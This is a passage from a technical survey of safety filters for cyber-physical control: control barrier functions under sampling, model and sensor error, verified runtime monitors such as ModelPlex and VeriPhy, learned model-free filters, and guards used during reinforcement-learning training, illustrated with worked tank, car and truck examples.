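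Faster sampling also helps the second-derivative margin more than the older ones. Each margin creates a strip along the edge of the safe set where h is not allowed to decrease. Halving ε halves the strip's width for the older margins but quarters it for the second-derivative margin. For the car, the second-derivative margin gives a strip 14 millimetres wide at ε = 0.1 and 0.14 millimetres wide at ε = 0.01.

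The guarantee lasts only while the program has a solution, and the car soon reaches a state where it has none. At h = 0.008, the filter requires h to rise, but full braking can only hold h constant, so no admissible command satisfies the tightened condition, even though braking would still be safe. Breeden and colleagues prove that a solution always exists for a short enough sampling period if, in every safe state, some command meets the barrier condition by a fixed margin. At the edge of the safe set, no command meets the braking barrier's condition with any margin. The earlier remedy, calculating the stopping distance for brakes of 4 m/s² instead of 5, ensures that a solution exists at every speed above 0.6 m/s.

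In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) add the same margin to barriers found by a sum-of-squares search. Their filter found a command at every step of every trajectory they evaluated for a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor, but they do not prove that it always will. A proof would need a barrier whose edge leaves the controller more room to push the state inward, which would shrink the certified safe set.

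Some designers accept a small violation instead. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly enlarged set is invariant if the error from holding the command between samples is small enough, which fast sampling can ensure. *Power System CBFs* (2026) finds that the enlargement is at most proportional to the sampling period. These results are useful if the designer has placed the edge of the safe set slightly inside the true limit.

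### Comparing one sample with the next

A *discrete-time* control barrier function restricts the value of h at the next sample instead of its present rate of change. The definition in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) requires that, from every safe state, the controller can make the next value of h at least β(h), where β is strictly increasing and β(0) = 0. A common choice is

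h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now)

with γ greater than 0 and at most 1. For the tank, this gives f ≤ γ(m − x)/ε, which is the proved guard when γ = 1. For the car, γ = 1 gives

(1 + u/B)(vε + uε²/2) ≤ h

At h = 1.2 this allows about 0.97 m/s², slightly more than the margin did, because it uses the exact next state. A dL envelope that allows any acceleration from which the car can still stop would have the same bound. But because u is squared, the filter again can't be a quadratic program, and according to the overview, the resulting optimisation problem is generally nonconvex.

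The condition also doesn't restrict the robot's motion between samples. Suppose a pillar of radius 1 stands at the origin, and a robot at (2, 0) moves at a velocity of (−4, 0) for one second, ending at (−2, 0). The function h = x₁² + x₂² − 1 equals 3 at both samples, so the command passes for every γ, although the robot's path runs through the pillar. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a buffer δ to the required value of h at the next sample. If δ is large enough to account for the motion between samples, the guarantee also holds between them.

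Searching for a discrete-time barrier is also harder. The next state depends on the controller, so an unknown controller appears inside the function h. Chaubey and colleagues explain that the search then remains nonconvex even if h is fixed. A numerical time step can also break relations the model depends on. Their model represents a vehicle's heading by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1. After an Euler step of length ε at turning rate ω, the sum is 1 + ω²ε². Chaubey and colleagues therefore search for the barrier in continuous time and deal with sampling afterwards.

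Xiao and Li correct their own approximation by changing when the controller acts. The controller defines a box around the last measured state and chooses a command that meets the condition everywhere in the box. It chooses a new command when the state leaves the box, so the guard must detect the exit promptly.

Barriers based on a simulated fallback need a similar adjustment. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates the fallback as the computer will run it, holding each command for a full sampling period, so the safe set accounts for the fallback's inability to change commands between samples.

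### Sampling-aware barriers

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, extend the margin to barriers of higher relative degree and to requirements that change over time. For a constant α and relative degree one, the condition at each decision is

h' ≥ −h(1 − e^(−αε))/ε + εM/2

where M bounds the size of h'' during the period. The first term comes from the continuous theory, in which h may shrink by a factor of e^(−αε) over one period. Its coefficient is always less than 1/ε, so no choice of α is unsafe. In the tank with α = 1 and ε = 2, the filter permits 0.22 litres per second instead of 0.5, and the level reaches about 0.93 litres.

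The following table compares the rules for the car at h = 1.2, with a speed of 10 m/s and ε = 0.1 seconds.

| Rule | Largest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | h after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition without a margin, α = 10 | 1.00 | −0.006 |
| Exact prediction of the next state, γ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| Second-derivative margin, α = 10 | 0.93 | 0.008 |
| Sampling-aware condition, α = 10 | −1.28 | 0.460 |
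| dL envelope that offers only full acceleration or full braking | −5.00 | 1.200 |

The sampling-aware filter brakes mainly because it keeps the gradual approach to the edge set by α = 10. With a much larger α, it would also allow about 0.93. The dL envelope in the last row is abrupt because its engineer gave it only two actions.

The extra caution can leave the filter without a solution, so Liu and colleagues give a relaxed version. It multiplies the value of h required at the end of the period by a variable between 0 and 1, and penalizes departures from 1. Even when the variable is 0, the condition requires h to be non-negative, so the relaxed version preserves safety. It does not guarantee a solution, though, and the car at h = 0.008 would still have none.

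In their simulations, a unicycle had to get past an obstacle of radius 1 and reach a target within five seconds, making a decision every 0.1 seconds. The standard high-order filter let it cross the obstacle's boundary when it started out heading straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side. The strict sampling-aware program became infeasible from these headings because of the safety constraint, and from 30 and 90 degrees because of the deadline. With the relaxed version, the unicycle reached the target safely from every heading tested.

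Calculating M exactly at every step can take too long, so they estimate it from three to five points within the period. The largest value at those points may be lower than M, so their formula includes a correction based on how fast the bound can change between points. The guarantee depends on this correction.

### Jumps and modes

Some changes are instantaneous, such as when a pendulum hits a wall and reverses its velocity, a gearbox changes gear, or a controller switches operating modes. A limit on h' does not constrain such a jump, because h can go from positive to negative without passing through the values in between.

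A hybrid program describes jumps with the same assignments, tests and choices that it uses for the controller. For example, a pendulum's impact is a test for contact followed by ω := −cω, where ω is the angular velocity and c is the fraction of speed the pendulum keeps. The impact is part of the control cycle, so the usual proof that one cycle preserves the loop invariant also covers the impact.

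A mode switch can violate a barrier condition even if the position and speed do not jump. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from a wall, and can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 2.5 m/s² on ice. On the dry road, its stopping distance is 10 metres and h is 5. If the road turns icy, the stopping distance doubles to 20 metres and h immediately drops to −5. The switch is unsafe even though each barrier is valid in its own mode.

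In dL, the engineer can let the road change at the start of each cycle by writing B := 5 ∪ B := 2.5. The proof of the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd then fails, because the next value of B may be smaller. The engineer has to either use the invariant v² ≤ 5d, which assumes ice throughout, or model where the ice can occur.

Barrier theory needs additional conditions for hybrid systems. Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) develop them in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* for models with a *flow set*, where the state moves continuously, and a *jump set*, where it may jump. The barrier conditions restrict rates of change during flows and the state that follows each jump. The filter therefore solves one optimisation problem while the state flows and another when it jumps, and the two problems may have different inputs.

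Their example is a pendulum that strikes a wall. During the swing, the controller chooses a force. At impact, it chooses the coefficient of restitution, which is c in the program above. Suppose the rebound speed must not exceed 1 m/s and the pendulum hits the wall at 2 m/s. If the controller proposes a coefficient of 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5.

The theory also allows states on curved spaces, such as an angle on a circle, and barriers with corners, which the L-shaped corridor would need. Jirwankar and colleagues write that they know of no similar construction of safety filters for hybrid systems in the literature.

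Their basic theorem, like a box formula in dL, is trivially true if the model has no solutions, so they give further conditions under which solutions exist and continue indefinitely.

### Getting an answer before the deadline

A guard must finish its calculation within the control period. A monitor only evaluates a fixed formula, as does a filter with one barrier and no actuator limits. With several constraints, the filter usually needs an iterative solver. According to Liu and colleagues, the worst-case amount of computation is proportional to the cube of the total number of variables and constraints. Most filters have few inputs, so their optimization problems remain small.

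A correct control decision can still be dangerous if it arrives late. Suppose the half-full 1-litre tank is filling at the permitted 0.25 litres per second and the next decision arrives after 2.4 seconds instead of 2. The level would reach 1.1 litres. Both the sampled-data margin and the dL proof assume that decisions are never late. The ModelPlex model monitor would detect the delay, but only afterwards.

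A solver may also stop at its iteration limit or find the quadratic program infeasible. The program does not specify what to send to the actuators in either case, so the filter needs a fallback too. For the car at h = 0.008, full braking is a safe choice.

Even a successful solver usually returns an approximation. If the largest safe inflow is 0.25 and the solver returns 0.251, the tank overflows by two millilitres after two seconds. The designer can tighten the constraint by more than the solver's tolerance, or check the answer separately before using it. Breeden and colleagues used the solver OSQP, and Liu and colleagues used MATLAB's quadprog, but the proofs in both papers assume that the command satisfies the constraint.

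### From monitor to machine code

Checking a formula is simpler than solving an optimization problem, but rounding, copying mistakes and compiler bugs can still make a correct monitor give a wrong verdict when it runs on a processor. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses these errors with an automated pipeline from a proved dL model to machine code.

The main example is a robot that can set its speed v, up to a maximum V, and must not hit an obstacle at distance d. The controller may drive at any permitted speed if d ≥ εV, and it may always stop. The pipeline first uses ModelPlex to wrap the unverified controller in a *sandbox* of monitor checks with a fallback. KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe if the measured motion agrees with the model. The motion check requires only that, t seconds after the decision, the remaining distance is at least v(ε − t).

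The next step replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. Lower bounds round down and upper bounds round up, and a result too large for 32 bits becomes infinite. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For example, with V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, the robot needs 5.5 centimetres to keep driving, so the result is unknown if the bounds on the distance are 5.4 and 5.6. The sandbox treats an unknown command check like a failed one and uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues prove in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that the original formula is true whenever the interval calculation returns true.

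The sandbox is a program in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Another theorem prover, HOL4, checks that the program implements the sandbox correctly, and the compiler's proof extends this result to machine code for ARM and x64 processors. The program clears unused memory after every control cycle so that a long clean-up does not delay a later decision.

The final theorem assumes that the user-supplied code for reading sensors and driving actuators behaves as specified, and that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory. The guarantee ends if the program runs out of memory and stops. It also depends on the real-arithmetic solver and a hand-written parser being correct. To reduce reliance on KeYmaera X, Bohrer and colleagues built a verified checker for its proofs, which rechecked the robot example in 6.5 seconds.

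In tests, the code ran on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the distance sensor's Python driver. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle under either a correct controller or a faulty one that sped up near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The implementation treated each sensor reading as exact, although the sensor could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, so the robot needed a separate safety margin of about that size.

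The pipeline also produced sandboxes for a train controller and for motion controlled by acceleration. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work supported a wider range of models by using *constructive hybrid games*, in which a proof also supplies a strategy for the controller.

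## When the dynamics model is wrong

A barrier function filter and a proof-derived monitor both use a model of the plant to predict the effect of a command. Every quadratic program the filter solves contains L_f h and L_g h, the model terms that predict how fast h will change. An error in f shifts the boundary between permitted and forbidden commands, and an error in g can also rotate it. If g has the wrong sign, as with a valve wired backwards, the filter's corrections push the state towards the unsafe region.

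In a dL proof, the dynamics model is the differential equation within α in the step J → [α]J, which shows that a control cycle α preserves the loop invariant J. The tank's controller monitor contains no differential equation, but the proof that its bound (m − x)/ε is safe assumes that the level changes at exactly the rate f. If the real level changes differently, the theorem is still true of the model but doesn't apply to the real tank.

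### A tank with an unexplained inflow

Suppose a leaking pipe adds δ = 0.05 litres per second to the tank. The true dynamics are x' = f + δ, while both guards still assume x' = f. The tank holds m = 1 litre, the filter uses α = 0.5 per second, and the controller always asks for more flow than the filter permits. A continuously acting filter then sends f = α(m − x), and the level follows

x' = α(m − x) + δ

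The tank's contents settle at m + δ/α = 1.1 litres, which is 0.1 litres above the maximum. A tank that starts half full passes its maximum after about 3.6 seconds. The safety condition, as the filter calculates it, holds the whole time because the filter uses −f for h' when the true value is −f − δ.

A larger α reduces the excess, to 0.01 litres at α = 5. But a digital filter needs α ≤ 1/ε on this tank, so the excess is at least δε. The proved bound also allows an excess of δε, so with ε = 2 seconds, a command that should just fill the tank raises the level to 1.1 litres.

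Both guards can allow for the leak if the designer knows a bound on it. A *robust* barrier condition requires h' ≥ −αh for the worst disturbance within the bound, which gives

f ≤ α(m − x) − δ

The prediction monitor's bound, derived earlier, is

f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

The two rules are the same when α = 1/ε. If the true inflow is 0.1 litres per second, twice the assumed bound, the robust filter with α = 0.5 again lets the level settle at 1.1 litres.

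The margin reduces the tank's usable capacity. If the pipe never leaks, the robust filter stops filling at 0.9 litres. The old fallback of closing the valves also no longer passes the test within 0.1 litres of the brim, because the largest permitted flow there is negative. The fallback has to drain the tank at 0.05 litres per second or more.

In a general control-affine system, a disturbance of size at most δ, added to the rate of change of the state, can lower h' by at most ‖∇h‖δ. The robust condition is therefore

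L_f h + L_g h u − ‖∇h‖δ ≥ −α(h)

The new term does not contain u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program. But h is harder to validate, because at every state some admissible command must satisfy the tighter condition.

### Attraction back to the safe set

An ordinary barrier condition gives some protection against model error because it drives a state that has left the safe set back toward it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proves that the safe set is stable if the condition also holds in a region around it.

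Known results about stable sets then apply. If the disturbance fades to zero at the edge of the safe set and is small enough outside, the safe set stays invariant and attractive. For example, under continuous filtering, a pump that delivers a tenth more than commanded never overfills the tank, because the permitted flow is zero at the brim and the error is therefore zero there too. If the disturbance persists at the edge but is small enough, the state approaches a larger set, h ≥ −γ, where γ grows with the disturbance and equals δ/α for the leaking tank. In general, the theorem shows that suitable limits exist but does not give their values.

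The actuators also need some capacity in reserve. The braking barrier for a car approaching a wall, h = d − v²/(2B), leaves none, because full braking only holds h constant. If the designer assumed B = 5 m/s² but the brakes achieve only 4.5, a car that starts braking at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, hits it at about 3.2 m/s. In this case the designer has to account for the error in h itself, by calculating the stopping distance for the weakest brakes the car might have.

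### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-state safety* accepts that a disturbance may push the state slightly outside the safe set and limits how far. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, consider a disturbance that adds to the command, so that the plant receives u + d instead of u. Their filter enforces

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/κ(h)

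where κ is a positive function that the designer chooses. The extra margin is largest where the input, and hence an error in it, affects h most.

For constant α and κ, the guarantee takes three lines. Write a for ‖L_g h‖ and let δ bound the disturbance, which can then lower h' by at most aδ:

h' ≥ −αh + a²/κ − aδ

Completing the square shows that a²/κ − aδ is never less than −κδ²/4. Therefore

h' ≥ −αh − κδ²/4

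and a state that starts in the safe set never falls below h = −κδ²/(4α). With κ = 40, the rule for the tank is f ≤ α(m − x) − 0.025. The leak then raises the level to 1.05 litres, exactly the limit that the formula gives.

The filter can run without δ, which the designer needs only to calculate the guarantee. A smaller κ strengthens the guarantee but makes the filter more conservative. Alan and colleagues therefore let κ grow with h, as κ₀e^(λh), which concentrates the margin near the edge of the safe set.

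### The truck experiments

Alan and colleagues tested this filter for following another vehicle, using a full-size class-8 truck (the heaviest American category) without a trailer. The function h is the gap minus a minimum safe distance that depends on both speeds. This distance is 2 metres when both vehicles are stationary and about 21.5 metres when both travel at 16 m/s. They modelled the truck as v' = u, meaning that it accelerates exactly as commanded. They fed the truck's controller a recording of a lead vehicle braking hard so that the runs were comparable.

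The ordinary filter kept h non-negative in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck, as did the unfiltered cruise controller. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, and at times the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 m/s² and tried nine settings of the robust filter, with three runs each. The last column of the table shows how much the truck's following distance, before any braking, exceeded the 25 metres its cruise controller aimed for.

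| κ₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Guaranteed minimum of h (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 22.09 | −40.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.99 | −151.9 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 | −202.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | −7.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −4.4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.45 | −253.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.86 | −7.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −1.03 | −5.6 | 2.2 |
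| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.27 | −3.8 | 2.2 |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero, but the guarantees did not predict which ones would. The setting with the strongest guarantee, −3.8 metres, had the lowest measured value of h, while a setting that guaranteed only −202.5 metres succeeded. A guarantee of −3.8 metres does not exclude a collision, since the safe distance between stationary vehicles is 2 metres. The successful runs are good evidence that the margin helps a real truck in this manoeuvre, but the theorem alone would not have justified expecting them to succeed.

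The bound δ came from the test runs, because Alan and colleagues considered the drive system too complicated to derive one from a model. A different load or a harder stop could produce a larger error. The delay also depends on the commands, but the theory treats it as an outside disturbance. The theory also assumes unlimited inputs, which the truck's brakes can't provide.

### Estimating the error while the system runs

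A fixed bound has to cover the worst case throughout operation. An *adaptive* control barrier function instead updates an estimate of the unknown part of the model as the system runs. One way is to start with a range of possible values and discard those inconsistent with the measurements.

Suppose the leak is constant and known only to be between 0 and 0.05 litres per second, and its true value is 0.01. The level sensor is accurate to 0.005 litres. The filter compares the measured rise over two seconds with the commanded rise. The combined error of the two readings is at most 0.01 litres, so the comparison gives the leak to within 0.005 litres per second. This shows that the leak is at most 0.02 litres per second, so the filter can reduce its margin from 0.05 to 0.02. With α = 0.5, the level at which filling stops rises from 0.92 to at least 0.98 litres.

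During those first two seconds, the filter still needs the original bound of 0.05. Later it needs an assumption about how fast the leak can change, because without one, old measurements don't bound the present leak. An adaptive filter that used only its best estimate would be unsafe whenever that estimate was too low.

If the error varies with the state, the designer can fit a function to it. Wabersich and colleagues devote the second half of their survey to such data-driven corrections, and give Gaussian process regression as a popular example. For each state x, this method returns an estimate μ(x) of the error and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger where there are few data. For the tank, a filter could enforce

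f ≤ α(m − x) − μ(x) − kσ(x)

where k sets the level of confidence. If μ is 0.04, σ is 0.01 and k is 2, the margin is 0.06 litres per second.

The guarantee is now probabilistic and depends on the statistical assumptions behind σ. A bound that holds with 95 per cent probability at one state does not hold with that probability over a whole run. The data also tend to be scarcest near the edge of the safe set, because a working filter usually keeps the system away from it. This makes σ large and the filter cautious where a good estimate would be most useful.

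### Filters learned without a model

*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a method that does not use f and g. It learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command, the next state, and the value of a constraint signal before and after. A non-negative signal means that the requirement holds. In the leaking tank, the signal would be m − x, and the recorded levels would already reflect the leak.

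One neural network estimates V, the value that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability would compute from a model, and V replaces h. A second network estimates how the command affects the rate of change of V, and its output replaces L_f h and L_g h. The filter then solves the usual quadratic program with these estimates, and the user still chooses α.

This model-free method still requires a control-affine system with known actuator limits and observations at a fixed interval, and its derivation assumes that the value function is differentiable. A related design, the Q-CBF filter, learns a value for each pair of state and command. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* notes that this approach needs neither explicit dynamics nor the control-affine form. *Safety with Agency*, a Princeton project, describes its Q-CBF filter as the first fully model-free filter based on control barrier functions,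 to its authors' knowledge.

In Kim and Kim's method, training repeatedly replaces the current estimate of V with an improved one. A discount rate λ, which gives less weight to the distant future, ensures that each replacement shrinks the largest error by a factor of e^(−λT), where T is the observation interval. Kim and Kim prove this for each of the two learned functions while the other stays fixed, and state that the estimates converge to the true solution "in the exact setting". In practice, both networks change together, learn from finite data and can only approximate the functions, so the theorem does not certify any particular trained filter.

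The discount also distorts V, so it is reduced during training, with the product λT falling from 0.1 to 0.0001. This makes the target more accurate, but each update removes a smaller share of the estimate's error. Halving an error takes about 7 exact updates when λT is 0.1 and about 6,900 when it is 0.0001.

All their tests were simulations. For a cart that had to stay within 1.4 units of the origin, the learned functions closely matched the exact solution at four observation intervals between 0.1 and 0.005. In a million calls after training, the quadratic program always had a solution for the cart and for two kinds of inverted pendulum. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose foot contacts violate the theory's assumptions, it had no solution in 0.2343 per cent of calls. In those cases, the filter applied the command that raised the estimated V fastest.

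These counts do not measure safety, because the program has a solution whenever the networks' outputs are compatible with each other, even if both describe the robot incorrectly. Training also involves constraint violations, since an episode ends when the constraint signal becomes negative. On a physical machine, each violation could cause damage. Training in a simulator avoids this damage, but the learned filter then inherits the simulator's errors.

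*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) identifies the central weakness of learned reachability as errors that can go in either direction. An estimate that is too low makes a filter needlessly cautious, but one that is too high lets an unsafe state pass as safe without any warning. Jang and Xiao design their network so that the remaining error makes the estimate too low rather than too high.

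Another response is to verify the network after training. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) states conditions under which a learned function is a valid filter. It then searches for states that violate them, trains the network on these counterexamples until it finds no more, and applies a stricter check. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the network as a quadratic program solver to make its structure easier to analyse. But a proof about unvisited states cannot rest on recorded transitions alone. It also needs a model, or at least a bound on how quickly the behaviour can change from one state to the next.

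### Detecting a deviation

The remedies so far prepare the guard for an error. The ModelPlex model monitor instead checks successive measurements against the model for signs that an error has occurred. Mitsch and Platzer demonstrate this in a simulation of the tank with a maximum level of 1 litre and a control decision every 2 seconds.

At t = 4 seconds, the controller proposed an unsafe flow. The controller monitor rejected the command before it took effect, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Normal operation then continued until t = 12, when an unexpected inflow of 0.05 litres per second began. The controller's command was within the permitted range, so the controller monitor accepted it. At t = 14, the model monitor detected that the level had risen by more than the commanded flow could explain. The fallback took over again, and the tank did not overflow.

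The alarm came after two seconds of leakage, which added 0.1 litres. Luckily, the controller had already reduced its flow. If it had used all the flow the monitor permitted, the level would have been 1.1 litres when the alarm sounded. The prediction monitor, with δ = 0.05, would have prevented this by leaving room for the leak.

The model monitor cannot detect some deviations. For example, a tank might be at 0.9 litres with the largest permitted inflow, 0.05 litres per second. A disturbance adds 0.2 litres per second during the first second and removes as much during the next. The level reaches 1.15 litres halfway through the two-second period but is 1 litre at the end, as the model predicts. Without a bound on the deviation, a monitor can only start the fallback at the first measurement that shows a problem, which Mitsch and Platzer call a best effort.

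The alarm is useful even when it comes too late to prevent a violation, because the operator learns from it that the safety proof no longer covers the system. If it sounds often, Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model. An ordinary filter gives no such signal. With the leaking tank, it would keep solving its quadratic program at every step while the level settled above the maximum.

### The same check in a filter

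A filter already has the previous state, the command it sent and the equations of the plant, which are enough for a similar check. It can use them to predict the next state and compare the prediction with the measurement. For the tank, it would subtract the commanded rise from the measured rise and divide by the sampling period to get the leak, 0.05 litres per second. For a nonlinear plant, the filter would have to integrate its model over the period, because L_f h and L_g h change as the state moves.

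Alan and colleagues made essentially this comparison after their truck runs, when they subtracted the commanded acceleration from the measured one to choose δ. If the filter made the comparison during operation, it could raise an alarm whenever the difference exceeded 4.5 m/s². An alarm would prove that the assumption behind the guarantee had failed, but the assumption could also fail without triggering one, because the measurements show only the average disturbance over each period.

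An engineer could also write the filter's plant equations as a hybrid program and use ModelPlex to derive the monitor from it. This would add a proof that the monitor's check matches the model, if ModelPlex can handle the differential equation. The filter would still correct commands while the monitor checked whether the plant's observed behavior fit the model.

Someone still has to choose how the system responds to an alarm. The filter could enlarge its margin, as an adaptive filter does, or hand control to a fallback. Neither would have helped the truck much if the alarm had first sounded during the emergency stop, because the error came from the brakes responding late, and any fallback would have used the same brakes.

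### Errors in the measurements

An accurate model does not help if the guard evaluates it at the wrong state. If the tank's sensor reads up to Δ litres too low, an ordinary filter lets the level settle up to Δ above the maximum, whatever the value of α. The filter can assume the worst and enforce

f ≤ α(m − x̂ − Δ)

where x̂ is the reading.

In most systems, the reading also affects L_f h and L_g h. An error in L_g h matters more when the command is large, so the margin needs a part that grows with the command:

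L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − (k₁ + k₂‖u‖)Δ ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants k₁ and k₂ bound how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. With one actuator, this condition splits into two linear ones and the filter remains a quadratic program. With several actuators, the filter becomes a second-order cone program, which belongs to a somewhat larger class of convex problems that standard solvers also handle. The constants can be large for a fast machine. For example, if a car travels at 20 m/s and its speedometer reads 19, the braking barrier with B = 5 underestimates the stopping distance by almost 4 metres.

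In dL, the engineer writes the sensor error into the model, and the proof shows what margin it requires. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a tank whose sensor is off by at most Δ, whose real inflow is at most k times the commanded one, and whose clock may run slow by a fraction r. The guard becomes

f ≤ (m − x̂ − Δ)(1 − r)/(kε)

For a reading of 0.5 litres with m = 1, ε = 2, Δ = 0.02, k = 1.1 and r = 0.05, the largest permitted inflow is 0.207 litres per second instead of 0.25. This model still does not cover the leaking pipe, because it multiplies the commanded flow by a factor and so gives zero inflow when the valves are shut.

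Sensor error also complicates the model monitor, which cannot observe the true state directly. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) require the controller to choose a command that is safe for every true state compatible with the reading. The monitor checks only whether some true state near the previous reading could have led to some true state near the present one. They prove that the loop invariant still holds if this check passes and the controller meets its stricter requirement. They treat actuator error similarly, checking whether some disturbance within the assumed bound explains the motion.

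A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a slow drift. Suppose the leaking tank's sensor can be off by up to Δ = 0.06 litres. Sensor error alone can then make two readings disagree with the model by up to 0.12 litres, so the monitor has to allow that much. The leak adds only 0.1 litres of disagreement in each two-second period. If the readings are accurate, the monitor accepts every step while the total error grows without limit.

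Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a running estimate. After each reading, the monitor keeps only the possible true values that are compatible with the whole history. In the tank, the accumulated discrepancy reaches 0.2 litres after two periods, no possible value remains, and the monitor raises an alarm. Their example is an aircraft that measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of at most 0.1. Readings of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74 would pass a pairwise check, because neighbouring readings differ by less than 0.2. But the first reading implies a true speed of at most 0.60 and the last implies at least 0.64, so the running estimate detects the contradiction.

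The monitor's formula initially represents the unknown true values with "there is" statements (existential quantifiers). Quantifier elimination has to remove these before the monitor can run, which can make the formula much longer. In a road traffic model with sensor error, the formula grew from 208 operators to 877, which a processor can still evaluate quickly.

All these results assume that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. A level sensor that sticks at one value breaks this assumption. The monitor detects the fault if the tank is filling, because the model predicts a rise that the readings do not show. If the valves are shut, the model predicts a constant level, which matches the stuck reading, so a leak into the tank could fill it without triggering an alarm.

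## Results with learned controllers

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts a neural network, the *policy*, to earn more reward. A controller trained this way is a demanding test for a guard because its first commands are close to random. Engineers can switch the guard on during training, afterwards, or both. All the experiments with learned controllers described here ran in simulation.

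### A filter that acts from the first command

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, trained policies with a barrier function filter. The filter uses the discrete-time barrier condition, with h linear in the state. A Gaussian process estimates the model's error from the data collected so far, and the filter keeps a margin for the estimate's uncertainty. A heavily penalised slack variable lets the quadratic program return a command even where the actuators are too weak to satisfy the condition.

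In the first task, a 1-metre, 1 kg pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's initial model overestimated both length and mass by 40 per cent. Cheng and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, each with and without the filter. During training, the pendulum went far outside the permitted range without the filter but never left it with the filter. In sample runs, the first policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the range, where the filter held it. The last policy kept the pendulum upright, and the filter no longer changed any commands.

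In the second task, five cars drove in a line and the learner set the acceleration of the fourth. The reward favoured saving fuel, and the filter enforced a gap of at least 2 metres. The filter's model ignored drag, and the simulation added noise to every car's acceleration. Almost every run without the filter ended in a collision, even late in training, whereas no run with the filter did. DDPG never found a good policy, but the filtered version was still safe, so safety did not depend on how well the learning went. Cheng and colleagues assume that h is valid and do not report how often the filter intervened.

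In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) later used the same pendulum with two other algorithms, PPO and SAC. They ended a run at the first violation and kept most rewards positive, so a policy that failed early earned less. They trained ten policies per algorithm without a filter and tested each one 100 times. The pendulum never left the range in these tests. On this task, then, a learner can arrive at a safe policy without a filter. The filter prevents violations during training, which matters most when training on a real machine.

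### Which command earns the reward

When a guard changes a command during training, the learning program has to credit the result to either the proposed command or the one that replaced it. In the earlier example of the half-full tank, the filter permits an inflow of 0.25 litres per second. If the policy proposes 0.8, the filter sends 0.25 and the tank fills safely.

If the program records the policy's command of 0.8, the data make 0.8 look like a good command. Training then doesn't push the policy to lower it, and the tank overflows without the filter. If the program records the filter's replacement of 0.25, the data describe what happened but contain nothing about the danger of 0.8. Many algorithms also assume that the policy chose the recorded command, but in this case the filter chose it. A third option is to record 0.8 and subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter intervenes,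 which discourages commands above 0.25.

Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network after each round to reproduce the sum of all the filter's past corrections, and the program adds its output to the policy's. In the tank, the second network would contribute −0.55, so a policy that still produced 0.8 would propose 0.25 in total, and the filter would have nothing to correct. The next round of learning therefore starts from the system's actual behaviour. Errors in the second network do not affect safety, because the filter still checks the total, but they invalidate a bound that Cheng and colleagues prove on how much performance can drop from one round to the next.

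### Removing the guard after training

Hamilton and colleagues wanted to know whether policies come to depend on the guard they train with. They were also sceptical of earlier comparisons, so they reran published code and found that some studies had given the safe learning methods easier starting states or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

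In their own study, they trained 880 policies on the pendulum and on a docking task in two and three dimensions. In the docking task, a 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from another, and must arrive within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The guard enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a spacecraft can obey the limit and still arrive too fast to dock.

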